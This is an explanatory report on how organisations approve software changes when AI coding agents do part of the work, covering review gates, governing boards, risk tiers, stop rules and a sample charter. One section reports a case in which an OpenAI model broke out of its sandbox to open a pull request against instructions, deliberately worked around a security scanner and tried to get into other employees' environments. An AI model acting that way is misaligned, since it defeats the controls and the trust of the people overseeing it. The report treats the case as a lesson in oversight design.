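# Review boards, approval gates and human sign-off for software engineering done partly by AI agents

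## How a software change is approved, and what coding agents alter

Software organisations usually change a product in small steps, and before each change reaches customers, a person or an automated rule has to approve it. Change approval is the general name for the processes used to make that decision, including committees, tests, reviews by colleagues and signatures. For most of the history of software, the people designing these processes could assume that a person had written the change. Many teams now give part of the writing to coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out software tasks over many steps with tools, such as editing files, running tests and submitting the result for review. Some teams also have agents review code, and a few let an agent's approval count.

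This report covers control of the engineering process, meaning which changes take effect and who authorizes them. It does not cover the AI features of finished products, such as whether a bank's chatbot gives customers sound answers. A coding agent can write payroll software that contains no AI, and somebody still has to decide whether that code goes live.

### One change, from request to production

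Suppose an online shop rounds the sales tax wrongly on some invoices. A customer complains, and a product manager writes a task to fix it. The manager is the first person who can stop the change, by leaving the task at the bottom of the list. If the task goes ahead, a developer opens a branch (a separate line of work that leaves the shared code untouched), edits a dozen lines and adds a test for the rounding. So far only the developer has seen the code, so only the developer can object to it.

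The developer then opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes submitted for checks and review before it joins a shared codebase. Automated tests then run, and a setting determines whether a failed test blocks the change. An approval gate is a point at which work cannot continue until the change meets a stated condition, while an advisory check reports a result and lets the work continue. On GitHub, a service where many teams keep their code, an administrator turns a test into a gate by listing it as a required check for the shared branch. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check lets the change through if it passes, but also if it ends as "skipped" or "neutral".

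Next, a colleague reads the altered lines and either approves them or asks for changes. If the lines are in the billing code, and billing has a code owner (a person or team whose approval the organisation requires for that part of the codebase), the owner has to approve them too. Either of them can stop the change. Their review also meets a common regulatory requirement, segregation of duties, which means that nobody may both make a change and approve it. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, recommends using this kind of peer review to meet that requirement.

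Merging makes the change part of the shared branch. Branch protection settings on the platform can block a merge until the required approvals and checks are present. An administrator can also have the platform cancel an approval when the author pushes further edits. But some people can overrule these blocks. By default, the restrictions do not apply to people with administrator rights, and if a reviewer who has asked for changes is away, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection.

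Deployment puts the merged code into production, the systems that customers use. In some firms, a change advisory board from outside the delivery team approves individual changes before they reach production and can hold them back. Other firms release in stages. The team behind Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, usually releases new behaviour to the company's employees first and can switch it off without a new deployment, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's account. After release, an on-call engineer monitors the error figures and can reverse the change, though some customers may already have received a wrong invoice by then.

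### The same change with agents doing the work

Now suppose the product manager's task goes to GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, a convenient example because GitHub documents its limits in detail. A person with write access assigns the task. The agent writes the fix on its own branch, the only one it can push to, and runs security scans on the result. A second agent, Copilot code review, reviews the fix, and the first agent tries to resolve the problems that the scans and the review find. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) extended automatically requested reviews to pull requests opened by bots. A person must still mark the draft as ready, approve it and merge it, because the writing agent cannot do any of these.

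According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, where a repository requires approvals, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the work does not count, so another reviewer has to approve it. Formally, then, every stopping point from the first run remains. But these are one vendor's defaults, and four things have changed even for teams that keep all of them.

The most visible effect of coding agents is a higher volume of changes. Writing code used to be slow enough to act as a filter, because a manager would not spend a developer's week on a doubtful idea. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company whose management had told it to double its output with AI. Pull requests there grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. According to @IT, Anthropic's daily merges rose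 from about 2,500 to over 30,000 between May and September 2026. Such companies still have a review step designed for the old volume, but its function has changed.

In the first run, at least the developer who wrote the code had read it, but in the second, possibly nobody has. At the company with the doubling order, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

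The evidence from public repositories is less clear. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub and found no recorded review on 61% of them. However, agents may be more active in projects that review little. When the researchers looked only at repositories with both agent and human authors, the gap with human pull requests reversed, with 29% of agent pull requests unreviewed, against 35% of human ones. Their counts also imply that a human took some part in reviewing about 30% of the agent pull requests and 31% of the human ones. But among reviewed pull requests, only humans did the reviewing for 8% of the agents' work, compared with 25% of the humans' work. About a quarter of the human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared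 with under 2% on human pull requests.

Whether a pull request gets human review may depend more on the habits of the person running the agents than on whether AI wrote the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review was less common on AI pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. Review was least common for people who run fleets of agents, with under 30% of their pull requests receiving it, down from roughly 50% for the same group in early 2024.

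None of these records can settle whether anybody looked. A developer may read an agent's work closely on their own machine and leave no trace, or approve it after a glance and leave a perfect one. In a survey that Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes, 82% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet 58% said they understood the intent of such code and not every detail. (A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey.)

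The third difference is which account acts. Copilot cloud agent signs its commits, the saved units of a change, as Copilot and names the requester as co-author. Other agents use a developer's own login, so the platform may record an agent's approval as that person's. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) found this at Manji's own company. Logs can also credit automation for a merge that a human reviewed. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) examined logs that showed which account carried out a merge but not who had decided on it. In 61% of the merges credited to automation, a human had finished reviewing before the bot carried out the merge.

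Finally, agents do things that never pass through a pull request. An agent sent to fix the tax rounding might also run a script that corrects old invoices directly in the database, call an outside service, or change a repository setting. GitHub warns in its guidance for large customers that agents run code in environments that may hold secrets (passwords and access keys) and triggers for infrastructure. Approval at the merge comes too late to prevent any of these actions. Even testing a change means running it, so by default GitHub doesn't run automated jobs on an agent's pull request until a person with write access approves the run. A team can turn off this requirement. It can also set up automations that start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event, without a person starting each task.

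### A body, a gate and a sign-off

An organisation that wants to control software changes has to design three things that are often all called "approval": a governing body, gates and sign-offs. The governing body sets the rules. It may be a policy board, a standing group that decides what approval each kind of change needs and grants exceptions, but does not approve individual changes. A gate enforces a rule at the point where work would otherwise proceed. A sign-off is an approval by a named person who has authority over the decision and is responsible for it.

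A review board can exist without an approval gate or human sign-off. DORA thinks a change advisory board should give up detailed code review but keep other jobs, including passing notices between teams and helping them improve their process. A board that did only those two jobs could meet every week and be useful without blocking or signing any change. A written rule can also exist without a gate to enforce it. *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, a draft circulated by the open-source compiler project LLVM, would require contributors to review their own AI-assisted work and be ready to answer questions about it. Compliance depends on whether contributors understand their work, which no platform setting can test.

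A gate without a board or a human sign-off is even easier to set up. One administrator makes tests mandatory, and from then on a failing change cannot merge. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) checked 316 repositories for a stated policy on agents' contributions and found one in only 7, so any gates in the others have no written rule about agents behind them. Some larger organisations deliberately build gates that need no human sign-off. Meta's RADAR system lets low-risk changes into the codebase after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model, and PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, has adopted a similar system called GreenLight, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). The software company StrongDM goes further and tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans,"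 as quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026).

The Linux kernel is the nearest real case of a sign-off without a gate. Its developers send changes by email, and each contributor ends the description with a "Signed-off-by" line certifying that they wrote the patch or have the right to pass it on. The project introduced the line to improve "tracking of who did what", according to kernel text reproduced by the code-review tool Gerrit. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* says that an agent must not add the line and that the human who submits the patch takes full responsibility for it. The example is imperfect because maintainers discussed the AI rule at a summit in 2025, which makes them a deciding body of sorts, and a maintainer still chooses whether to take each patch. But the line itself doesn't block any change. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved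 in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, who pressed for the rule, promised to write it down without committing to enforce it.

A firm can reasonably choose to leave out one of the three, but if it does so by accident, it can end up with a well-enforced rule and no idea who is accountable for the result. In the survey that Kerner describes, respondents considered a case in which one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Asked who is accountable for how the code then behaves, 48% named the person who had requested the change and 14% named the person who had approved it. Under GitHub's guidance, whoever triggered the agent is treated as first reviewer and co-author, and the approver shares responsibility.

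### Speed, oversight and accountability as measurements

Arguments about approval usually trade these three words against one another, which is hard to do honestly until each has a number attached.

Speed is measured as lead time, the time from submitting a change to its running in production. Sources choose different start and end points. Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, starts when the developer commits the code to version control. Manji measures from the opening of a pull request to its merge, which leaves out deployment. Others start at the original request, and the choice can greatly affect the result. GitLab's *Redesign how your team ships software with AI agents* (2026), a vendor's guide, gives a hypothetical delivery cycle of 281 days, about 32 of them spent coding. Cutting coding time by 50% would save 16 days, or 6% of the cycle. The guide recommends tracing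 one small, real change from request to production and marking every wait and handoff.

The measure of oversight is the share of all harmful changes that the process catches. Counting approvals does not show this, since a reviewer who approves everything produces many of them. Teams can estimate the harmful changes that got through with two standard proxies: change failure rate, the share of deployed changes that cause an incident or need a fix or reversal, and revert rate, the share of merged changes that the team later undoes. Both miss harm that nobody has noticed yet. Counting the harmful changes that were caught is harder, because a team has to record each time a test or reviewer turned back a change with a real fault. Few organisations track even the ones that got through. In the survey that Kerner describes, 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production,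 and 24% said they track no review metrics.

Once agents raise the volume of changes, rates also need to be reported with totals, because a rate can fall while the total rises. By April 2026, pull requests per developer at the company with the doubling order had risen 80% and reverts per developer had risen 40%, so the share of pull requests reverted had fallen by about a fifth.

Accountability here means that someone can later find out who decided and on what basis. It is the least often measured of the three and probably the easiest to test. The test is to give a random sample of merged changes to a person who had no part in them and count how often that person can name the decider and the evidence the decider had. The sample should include old changes, because *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) notes that GitHub's audit log keeps the record of an approval for 180 days. The log also does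 not distinguish an approval from a review that only left comments. The study worked from published documents and contains no case in which a dispute depended on a missing record, so it is still unknown how often these gaps cause harm.

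## Setting up the governing bodies and dividing decisions among them

An online shop that has an agent fix its tax rounding must decide whether to merge the fix. It must also decide what approval billing code needs in general, what the agent's account can access, who may switch the agent off outside working hours, and whether any of these rules catch faults. One committee could make all these decisions, but it would spend most of its meetings on individual changes and also judge its own work.

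### Six bodies and their decisions

The change advisory board, the policy board and the code owners can share these decisions with three other bodies. A platform team runs the tools that other engineers use, and in a firm with coding agents it can also own the agents' identities (the accounts they act under) and their permissions. An independent risk or audit function checks whether everyone else follows the rules, and an incident review meets after a failure to find the causes and assign repairs. A workable division between them looks like this:

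| Body | What it decides | Members | Rhythm | Veto | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change advisory board | Whether and when a single change goes to production | Operations, security and business managers from outside the delivery team | Weekly, with extra meetings for urgent changes | Over each change it sees | Approves a long list without examining it |
| Policy board | What approval each kind of change needs, and who gets an exception | Heads of engineering, security and platform, a business manager, working engineers | Monthly, with exceptions handled in between | Over rules and exceptions | Writes rules without seeing their effects |
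| Platform team | Which account an agent uses and what that account can reach | Engineers who run the repositories and deployment tools | Daily work, with a quarterly check of permissions | Can refuse or withdraw an agent's access | Grants broad access to save time and never takes it back |
| Code owners | Whether a change to their part of the code is sound | At least two engineers who maintain that part | As changes arrive | Over changes to their part | Hold up the queue, or approve without reading |
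| Risk or audit function | Whether the other bodies do what the rules require | People who report to the directors and not to engineering managers | Twice a year | None, but it reports to the directors | Arrives too late, or lacks the skill to judge the work |
| Incident review | What went wrong and who repairs it | The people involved, with a chair from another team | Within a week of a serious incident | None, but it assigns repairs with dates | Adds another approval after every failure |

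The platform team may have more power than its place in the hierarchy suggests. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, point out that a board inside a company can't enforce its decisions and depends on good relations with management. They were writing about boards that advise AI companies on ethics, so the comparison with engineering is loose. An engineering firm can also write the board's rule into branch protection, so that it binds managers too. But whoever holds the administrator accounts can remove the rule, so changes to those settings need approval from someone outside the platform team.

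Banks and many other large companies divide risk management among three lines of defence, a model described in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022). The first line provides the product and manages its risks. The second line supplies expertise and challenges how the first line manages risk. The third line, internal audit, checks both and reports to the governing body, usually the board of directors. In a software firm, delivery teams and code owners would be in the first line and the policy board in the second. The platform team would be in both, since it builds tools and polices their use.

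Schuett found no good studies of whether the model reduces risk, although 88% of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said in 2021 that their organisations used it. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. In one survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, though their perceptions may be wrong. Critics of the model also complain that spreading responsibility over several lines leaves nobody in charge. A firm can guard against this by recording one person or body as responsible for each decision.

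### The evidence on boards that approve single changes

The best-known case against change advisory boards comes from *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim. It uses data from the annual State of DevOps surveys of 2014 to 2017, in which people working in software described their own organisations. *Accelerate* examined how approval by an external body, such as a manager or a board, related to four measures of delivery: lead time, deployment frequency, time to restore service after a failure, and change failure rate. External approval was associated with worse results on the first three and had no correlation with change failure rate. The book concluded that external approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all," as quoted by Yates in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*.

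The result on speed is easy to believe, because changes have to wait for the board to meet. Yates calculates that if a board meets once a week, a change that took an hour to write may wait 168 hours for approval. Paperwork adds to the wait. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a manager at Morgan Stanley on an engineer who counted 81 steps to create the paperwork for one line of code and get it approved.

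The result on failures is weaker than the stated conclusion suggests. Yates mentions that firms often set up a board after a run of failed deployments. If so, boards are more common in firms with fragile systems, and the surveys would find no correlation even if boards had brought those firms' failure rates down to the average. The bias could also favor boards, since a cautious firm may have both a board and better tests. The surveys also rely on respondents' perceptions. Toby Weston, who helped run DORA's survey at Deutsche Bank, warns in the Team Topologies article that experienced teams may rate themselves more harshly than beginners do.

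DORA repeated the comparison in 2019 and found that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. It again found no sign that such approval went with fewer failures. Boards could cause harm by slowing approval, which leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches that fail more often. DORA reports support for this explanation, which is more informative than the correlation alone because a firm can check it by comparing the size of its releases before and after a board meeting.

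*Implementing Technology Change*, a 2021 report by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, analysed records of over a million changes that 23 wholesale, retail and insurance firms made in 2019. About 68,000 were major changes, meaning those that a firm considered high in risk or impact. Of these, 3.8% led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Change advisory boards were one of the main controls on major changes. They approved over 90% of those they reviewed, and in some firms the board rejected no changes all year.

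The FCA took this as a reason to question boards as a check on quality, and suggested that many of them work more like air traffic control. However, the approval rate alone doesn't show what share of harmful changes a board catches. Suppose two boards each approve 90% of 1,000 major changes, and 3.8% of the 900 approved changes, about 34, cause an incident. If all 100 changes the first board rejected would also have caused incidents, it caught 100 of 134 harmful changes, or 75%. If the second board picked its 100 rejections at random, it caught about 4 of 38, or roughly 10%.

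A board that never rejects a change may still be useful. Teams are more likely to write a rollback plan if they expect the board to ask about it, and a board member may get a change fixed before the vote. A firm can check whether the board is useful by recording what it asked teams to alter and whether each alteration removed a real fault. If a year of minutes contains no such case, the board is probably only scheduling changes.

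Other results in the FCA review complicate the case against formal control. Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had a lower proportion of incidents from change than firms with newer ones. Firms that did more of their work in the DevOps style, which joins development and operations and relies on automation, had a slightly higher failure rate, though the FCA considered the sample too small to be conclusive. The Team Topologies article cites the review in support of DevOps but omits this result. One of its authors runs a company that sells tools for tracking software changes. However, the FCA also found that firms making smaller and more frequent releases had fewer problems.

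All of these data predate coding agents. Firms in the FCA's sample averaged roughly 50 major changes a week. If a single two-hour meeting covered a week's changes, each would get under two and a half minutes. If agents tripled the number of changes, as happened with pull requests at the company whose management ordered double the output, each would get less than one minute.

DORA's newer research raises concerns about both speed and safety. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses and over 100 hours of qualitative data, and concludes that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, sums up one result as higher throughput, often with less stability. In *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), DORA expects most organisations to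 have a temporary dip in productivity and a period of instability when they adopt AI. According to Google Cloud, which runs DORA, testing and change approvals often become bottlenecks in that period. A slow board is therefore a bigger problem than before, but less stable software also needs more checking somewhere. These findings are about the use of AI and do not compare forms of approval.

A large firm could make that comparison itself by randomly assigning major changes to the board or to a knowledgeable colleague for review, then comparing failure rates and lead times. At a failure rate of 3.8%, it would need about 1,200 changes in each group to have a good chance of detecting that one method halves the rate. That is about a year of major changes at an average firm in the FCA's sample. Smaller firms can't run such a test and have to study individual cases.

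Boards are known to take time, and their benefit has not yet been proven. A firm that already has one need not abolish it immediately, because it may have no other control on risky changes. Yates suggests letting a change skip the board if colleagues have reviewed it, the tests pass, an automated pipeline deploys it and the team has had few recent failures. The board then has more time for the other changes.

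### The policy board and what it cannot see

The main argument for a policy board is that its work grows with the number of kinds of change, which rises much more slowly than the number of changes. A rule that two people must approve any change to payment code takes one meeting to adopt and can then cover thousands of pull requests. It also applies the same way on a Friday afternoon as on a Monday morning. Under DORA's advice, some individual business decisions, such as accepting a risk to release earlier, would still need senior sign-off.

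A distant board, however, may not see how its rules work in practice. If it requires human approval for every agent's pull request, engineers could approve within seconds or submit the agent's work under their own names, and the board's report would still show full compliance. Schuett describes a similar weakness in the three lines model, where the second line may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. The FCA's review contains a possible example. Company directors were generally confident in their ability to assess risks and approve major changes, but most of the firms did not effectively track changes made by outside suppliers.

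Schuett and colleagues advise boards not to depend on management for information, since managers may delay bad news or hide it in long documents. They recommend combining several sources and building relationships with a few trusted employees. For a policy board, the easiest independent source to use is the code. At each meeting, members can read ten randomly chosen, recently merged changes and ask the approvers what they looked at. Because the changes have already merged, the board does not become another gate. It should also see how long changes wait under each rule and how many the team later reverts. Reserving two seats for working engineers, who rotate every six months, would help the board hear about workarounds.

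I would expect the reading of real changes to matter more than the membership, but no study has tested either.

Schuett and colleagues warn that a board will tend towards inaction if its voting rules require too many members present or too large a majority. In software approval, the effect of inaction depends on what the board was asked to decide. A team waiting for an exception remains bound by the strict rule, but if the board cannot agree on a stricter rule after an incident, the agents keep their access. The charter should state what happens when the board does not decide.

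Management also must not be able to bypass the board quietly. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced, without consulting them, plans for taser-equipped drones in schools. An engineering firm sometimes has good reason to overrule its policy board, for example when a security fix can't wait. The firm can require the executive who does so to send a written reason to the board and the auditor.

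### Stopping agents and granting emergency exceptions

Stopping an agent usually just delays work, while a wrong action in production can do much more harm, so far more people should have the power to stop agents than to restart them. Any engineer should be able to stop a single agent without asking, and the engineer on call should be able to stop all of them. Stopping can also do damage, for instance if an agent is halfway through moving customer records, so the platform team needs to rehearse halting new work while bringing current work to a safe point. The firm also has to accept some false alarms, because people who are blamed for them will hesitate to stop an agent next time.

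An exception should expire on a stated date, because people forget to withdraw permissions. But a stop should remain until someone lifts it, because if it expired automatically, the agents would resume work without anyone having decided that they should.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a stop of this kind. OpenAI had allowed limited, monitored internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and the model did things that earlier evaluations had not revealed. In one experiment, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the public project it was working on asked for results as a pull request. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then opened the pull request on GitHub. In another task, it deliberately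 worked around a security scanner. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants in the project had already seen the method and used it.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new evaluations. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable by itself. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the missed ones low in severity. One of those was a failed attempt to get into other employees' computing environments, which a reviewer from outside the project might have rated more severe. OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks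 later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

Other firms can copy the replay test, which makes the agent's return depend on the failures that caused the stop. The test is not conclusive, because a model may behave differently on a second run. OpenAI does not say who ordered the pause, how long it lasted or who approved the return. A firm writing its own rules should settle these points in advance and consider who may dismiss an alarm. In OpenAI's system, the user can examine a paused session and let it continue, but the user also wants the task finished. A firm could let the user clear the first alarm in a session and send later ones to someone else.

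Paused work can also resume in stages. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company tightened its controls again in August 2026 after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI restored a narrower, more secure way of running code and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the new environments, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused.

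Emergency exceptions let a change through without its usual approval, normally because waiting would prolong an outage. In the FCA's sample, emergencies made up 3% to 5% of all changes, but almost 20% in some firms. On average, 1.5% of them caused a new incident, slightly less than for other changes, although the FCA notes that staff may not open a new incident when one is already under way. A high share of emergency changes may come from old systems that break often, and the FCA did find a link between the two. Teams may also use the emergency route because the normal one is too slow. DORA advises making the normal process fast enough to handle emergencies too.

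The engineer on call should be able to approve an emergency change alone, but only to limit harm that is already happening, and only until the incident ends. An agent may write the fix, but it should not be able to declare the emergency, or it could exempt its own work from review. Every emergency change should leave a record. On the next working day, an engineer from another team uses that record to review the change and decide whether it stays.

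### A charter for a firm of 200 engineers

Consider a firm with 200 engineers in 25 teams, most of them using coding agents. It has a platform team of eight, a small security team and no internal audit department. A separate change advisory board would probably cost it more than it gained, so it posts a daily list of planned releases to prevent clashes and gives the other decisions to a policy board and to named people. Its charter fits on one page:

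1. The policy board sets the approval rules for software changes and agents' permissions. It does not approve individual changes.
2. The members are the head of engineering (chair), the security lead, the platform lead, an operations manager and two engineers from delivery teams, who serve for six months. Four members make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. A tied vote leaves the current rule in place.
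3. The board meets monthly for 90 minutes and begins by reading ten merged changes picked at random.
4. Decision rights, response times and appeals are as follows.

| Decision | Who decides | Time allowed | Appeal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge an ordinary change | A colleague, plus the code owner if there is one | 1 working day | The team's engineering manager, who finds another qualified reviewer |
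| Change an approval rule | Policy board | Next monthly meeting | Chief technology officer |
| Grant an exception of up to 30 days | Two board members from outside the team that asks | 1 working day | Policy board |
| Give an agent new permissions | Platform lead and security lead together | 2 working days | Policy board |
| Stop one agent | Any engineer, alone | At once | Platform lead and security lead |
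| Stop all agents | Engineer on call, platform lead or security lead, alone | At once, with a review by the head of engineering within 24 hours | Chief technology officer |
| Restart agents after a stop | Platform lead and security lead together | 1 working day after they receive the test results | Policy board |
| Make an emergency change | Engineer on call, alone | At once, with a review by another team on the next working day | Head of engineering, after the review |

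5. Exceptions end on their stated date. Stops remain in force until the people named above lift them.
6. The board answers appeals within three working days and may meet by video. Nobody votes on an appeal against their own decision. If the board lacks a quorum, the chief technology officer decides.
7. The chief technology officer may overrule the board in writing, with reasons, and sends a copy to the board and the independent reviewer.
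8. An incident review meets within five working days of a serious incident. If it proposes a new approval, it must explain how that approval would have caught the failure.
9. An independent reviewer, who reports to the directors, checks a sample of changes, exceptions and stops twice a year.

The firm would adjust the definition of "ordinary change" after sorting its changes by risk. The independent reviewer could be a contractor, or someone from finance with technical help. Schuett suggests that AI research labs without an internal audit team assign these duties to at least one person, and the same minimum seems reasonable here.

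The board can meet these response times only if exceptions are rare. If each engineer merges three changes a week, the firm handles 600. If 2% of them need an exception, two board members must review 12 requests a week. At 15 minutes per member for each request, that takes six hours of their combined time. A busier board would do better to change the rule that causes the requests than to recruit more members.

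Suppose a support engineer notices at 6 p.m. on a Friday that an agent has started rewriting old invoices, and stops the agent. The engineer on call then merges an emergency fix, which another team reviews on Monday. The billing team wants the agent back before the end of the month, but the platform and security leads won't restart it until they have seen it run correctly on copies of the invoices. When the billing team appeals, neither lead may vote, which leaves four members, just enough for a quorum. If one of those four is on holiday, the appeal goes to the chief technology officer.

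## Sorting changes by risk

The example firm's charter lets a colleague approve an ordinary change, so the firm has to decide which changes are ordinary. It can do this with risk tiers, which are classes of changes that have the same approval requirements because they could cause similar harm.

### Why one rule for every change fails

If the firm reviewed all 600 of its weekly changes as strictly as payroll code requires, with two colleagues each spending half an hour on every change, reviews would take 600 hours a week, or three hours per engineer. Much of that time would go to changes such as a new label on a button. Reviewers who have read fifty harmless changes in a row are also likely to skim the next one. If the firm reviewed every change as lightly as a button label, a reviewer could miss a fault in the payroll code and let it reach production.

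Some large companies have frozen code changes for short periods. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes how "FAANGCompany" (a pseudonym) used to block all code changes around major revenue events such as the holiday season. These freezes lowered risk but reduced developers' productivity, and the company has moved to controls that vary with the risk of the change. Meta (2025) says it eliminated major code freezes with the help of its Diff Risk Score, a model that predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident.

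Applying a light rule to every change is no better. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that about 5% of commits to production at the streaming service Prime Video led to an incident that the company traced to the change. If the example firm's changes failed as often, it would have 30 incidents a week, and a single rule would not direct reviewers to the changes behind them.

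### What makes a change risky

The obvious way to start sorting changes is by the harm they could do. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), which US federal agencies use, rates harm as low, moderate or high, separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A low rating means a failure would have a limited adverse effect on the organisation or on individuals. Separate ratings are useful for a change like the tax-rounding fix, which can't leak a secret but can make every invoice wrong.

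Reach is the number of customers and systems that a fault would affect before someone stopped it. A staged release can reduce it.

Teams can easily overestimate how reversible a change is, because restoring the old code does not always undo the change's effects. A team can revert the rounding fix in minutes, but if an agent also runs a script that overwrites past invoices, the team can recover the originals only if somebody kept copies.

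Data sensitivity covers both the data the agent sees while working and the data the finished code will handle. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) defines it only by the data the agent sees. Under that definition, writing a program that exports every customer's address would not count as a sensitive task if the agent saw no addresses while writing it.

A tiny change can belong in the strictest tier if it has a regulatory effect, because the law may require a control regardless of size. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that Meta's automatic approval system, RADAR, excludes code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting.

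In a practitioner's opinion piece, *AI-Assisted Development Without Chaos*, Garcia (2026) also considers how easily a team would notice a failure and how good its automated tests are when judging risk. Good tests make a payroll fault less likely but no less harmful, so Garcia would keep human approval for high-risk changes even when every test passes.

A statistical score can help sort changes, but it misses a lot. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of early risk models at Meta. With the baseline model, holding back the riskiest 5% of changes would have caught 18.7% of severe incidents, and holding back the riskiest half would have caught 84.6%. Firms without Meta's resources can try *DRS-OSS* (2025), an open-source scoring tool that runs on a single 20 GB graphics processor. These models learn from past incidents and are weakest on new kinds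 of failure, so it is safer to let a score raise a change's tier than lower a tier set by a written rule.

### Whether AI authorship should raise the tier

Many open-source projects already treat AI authorship as relevant. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies on AI contributions, mostly from very popular projects. They found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions, but 67.3% require a high level of human involvement and 48.8% require contributors to disclose their use of AI. These projects receive work from strangers, though, while an employer knows who is running its agents.

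The best evidence for a stricter tier comes from *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), which tracked merged pull requests by agents and humans in popular open-source repositories. The study counted a later pull request as a fix only if human annotators, or a language model checked against human labels, classified it as repairing the specific earlier change. Within 30 days, 3.68% of the agents' changes and 2.34% of the humans' changes needed such a fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The comparison does not adjust for task difficulty, and the agents are older ones, since the changes date from the first half of 2025.

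Other evidence points the other way. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, compared revert rates for agents and humans in the same projects. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones. For Aider, another agent, the rates were 0.17% and 0.90%. But a third agent, OpenHands, did worse than humans, at 1.38% compared with 1.03%. At the company whose management ordered double the output, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found that developers opened more bug fixes in the week after an AI-labelled pull request, but also more new features. The increase in fixes beyond this general rise in activity was 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The study calls this result suggestive because it could not link each fix to the change it repaired.

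An authorship rule is also hard to enforce, because searching for an agent's own account can miss most of its commits. Khosravani and Mockus traced 850,157 commits to Claude Code by combining several methods, and the account search found only 3.3% of them.

Garcia thinks teams should judge a change by what could happen if it is wrong, whoever wrote it. The data mostly support this. Even if agents' changes do have 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix, other differences between changes matter more. In Abreu and colleagues' data, the riskiest 5% of changes caused nearly four times their share of severe incidents.

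Authorship is more useful for judging risk when a firm tracks how well each agent does each kind of task. RADAR does this for runbooks, which are stored instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. Changes from runbooks with strong safety records can merge without human review if their risk score is among the safest 50% and they pass the other checks. The limit is the safest 20% for other bots and, by default, the safest 5% for human authors.

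A sensible default is to give a change the same risk tier whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. But if nobody on the team can explain the change, it should go up a tier until somebody can. This applies equally to code written by a colleague who has since left.

Firms can also rate the agents themselves. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) sorts agents into three tiers, and Tier 3, the strictest, may require approval by the company's board before deployment. Kang's strictest tier is Tier 1, so a firm that uses both systems should name its tiers in words.

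### Kang's model step by step

Kang's Oversight Classification Model is for regulated firms such as banks. It assigns a tier to each coding task before the agent writes any code, using four inputs:

- **Regulatory impact** is strategic if the code affects a function for which a regulator requires human oversight, such as credit approval, and otherwise non-strategic.
- **Customer proximity** is direct, indirect or internal.
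- **Reversibility** is irreversible, partial or full.
- **Data sensitivity** is personal, business or public.

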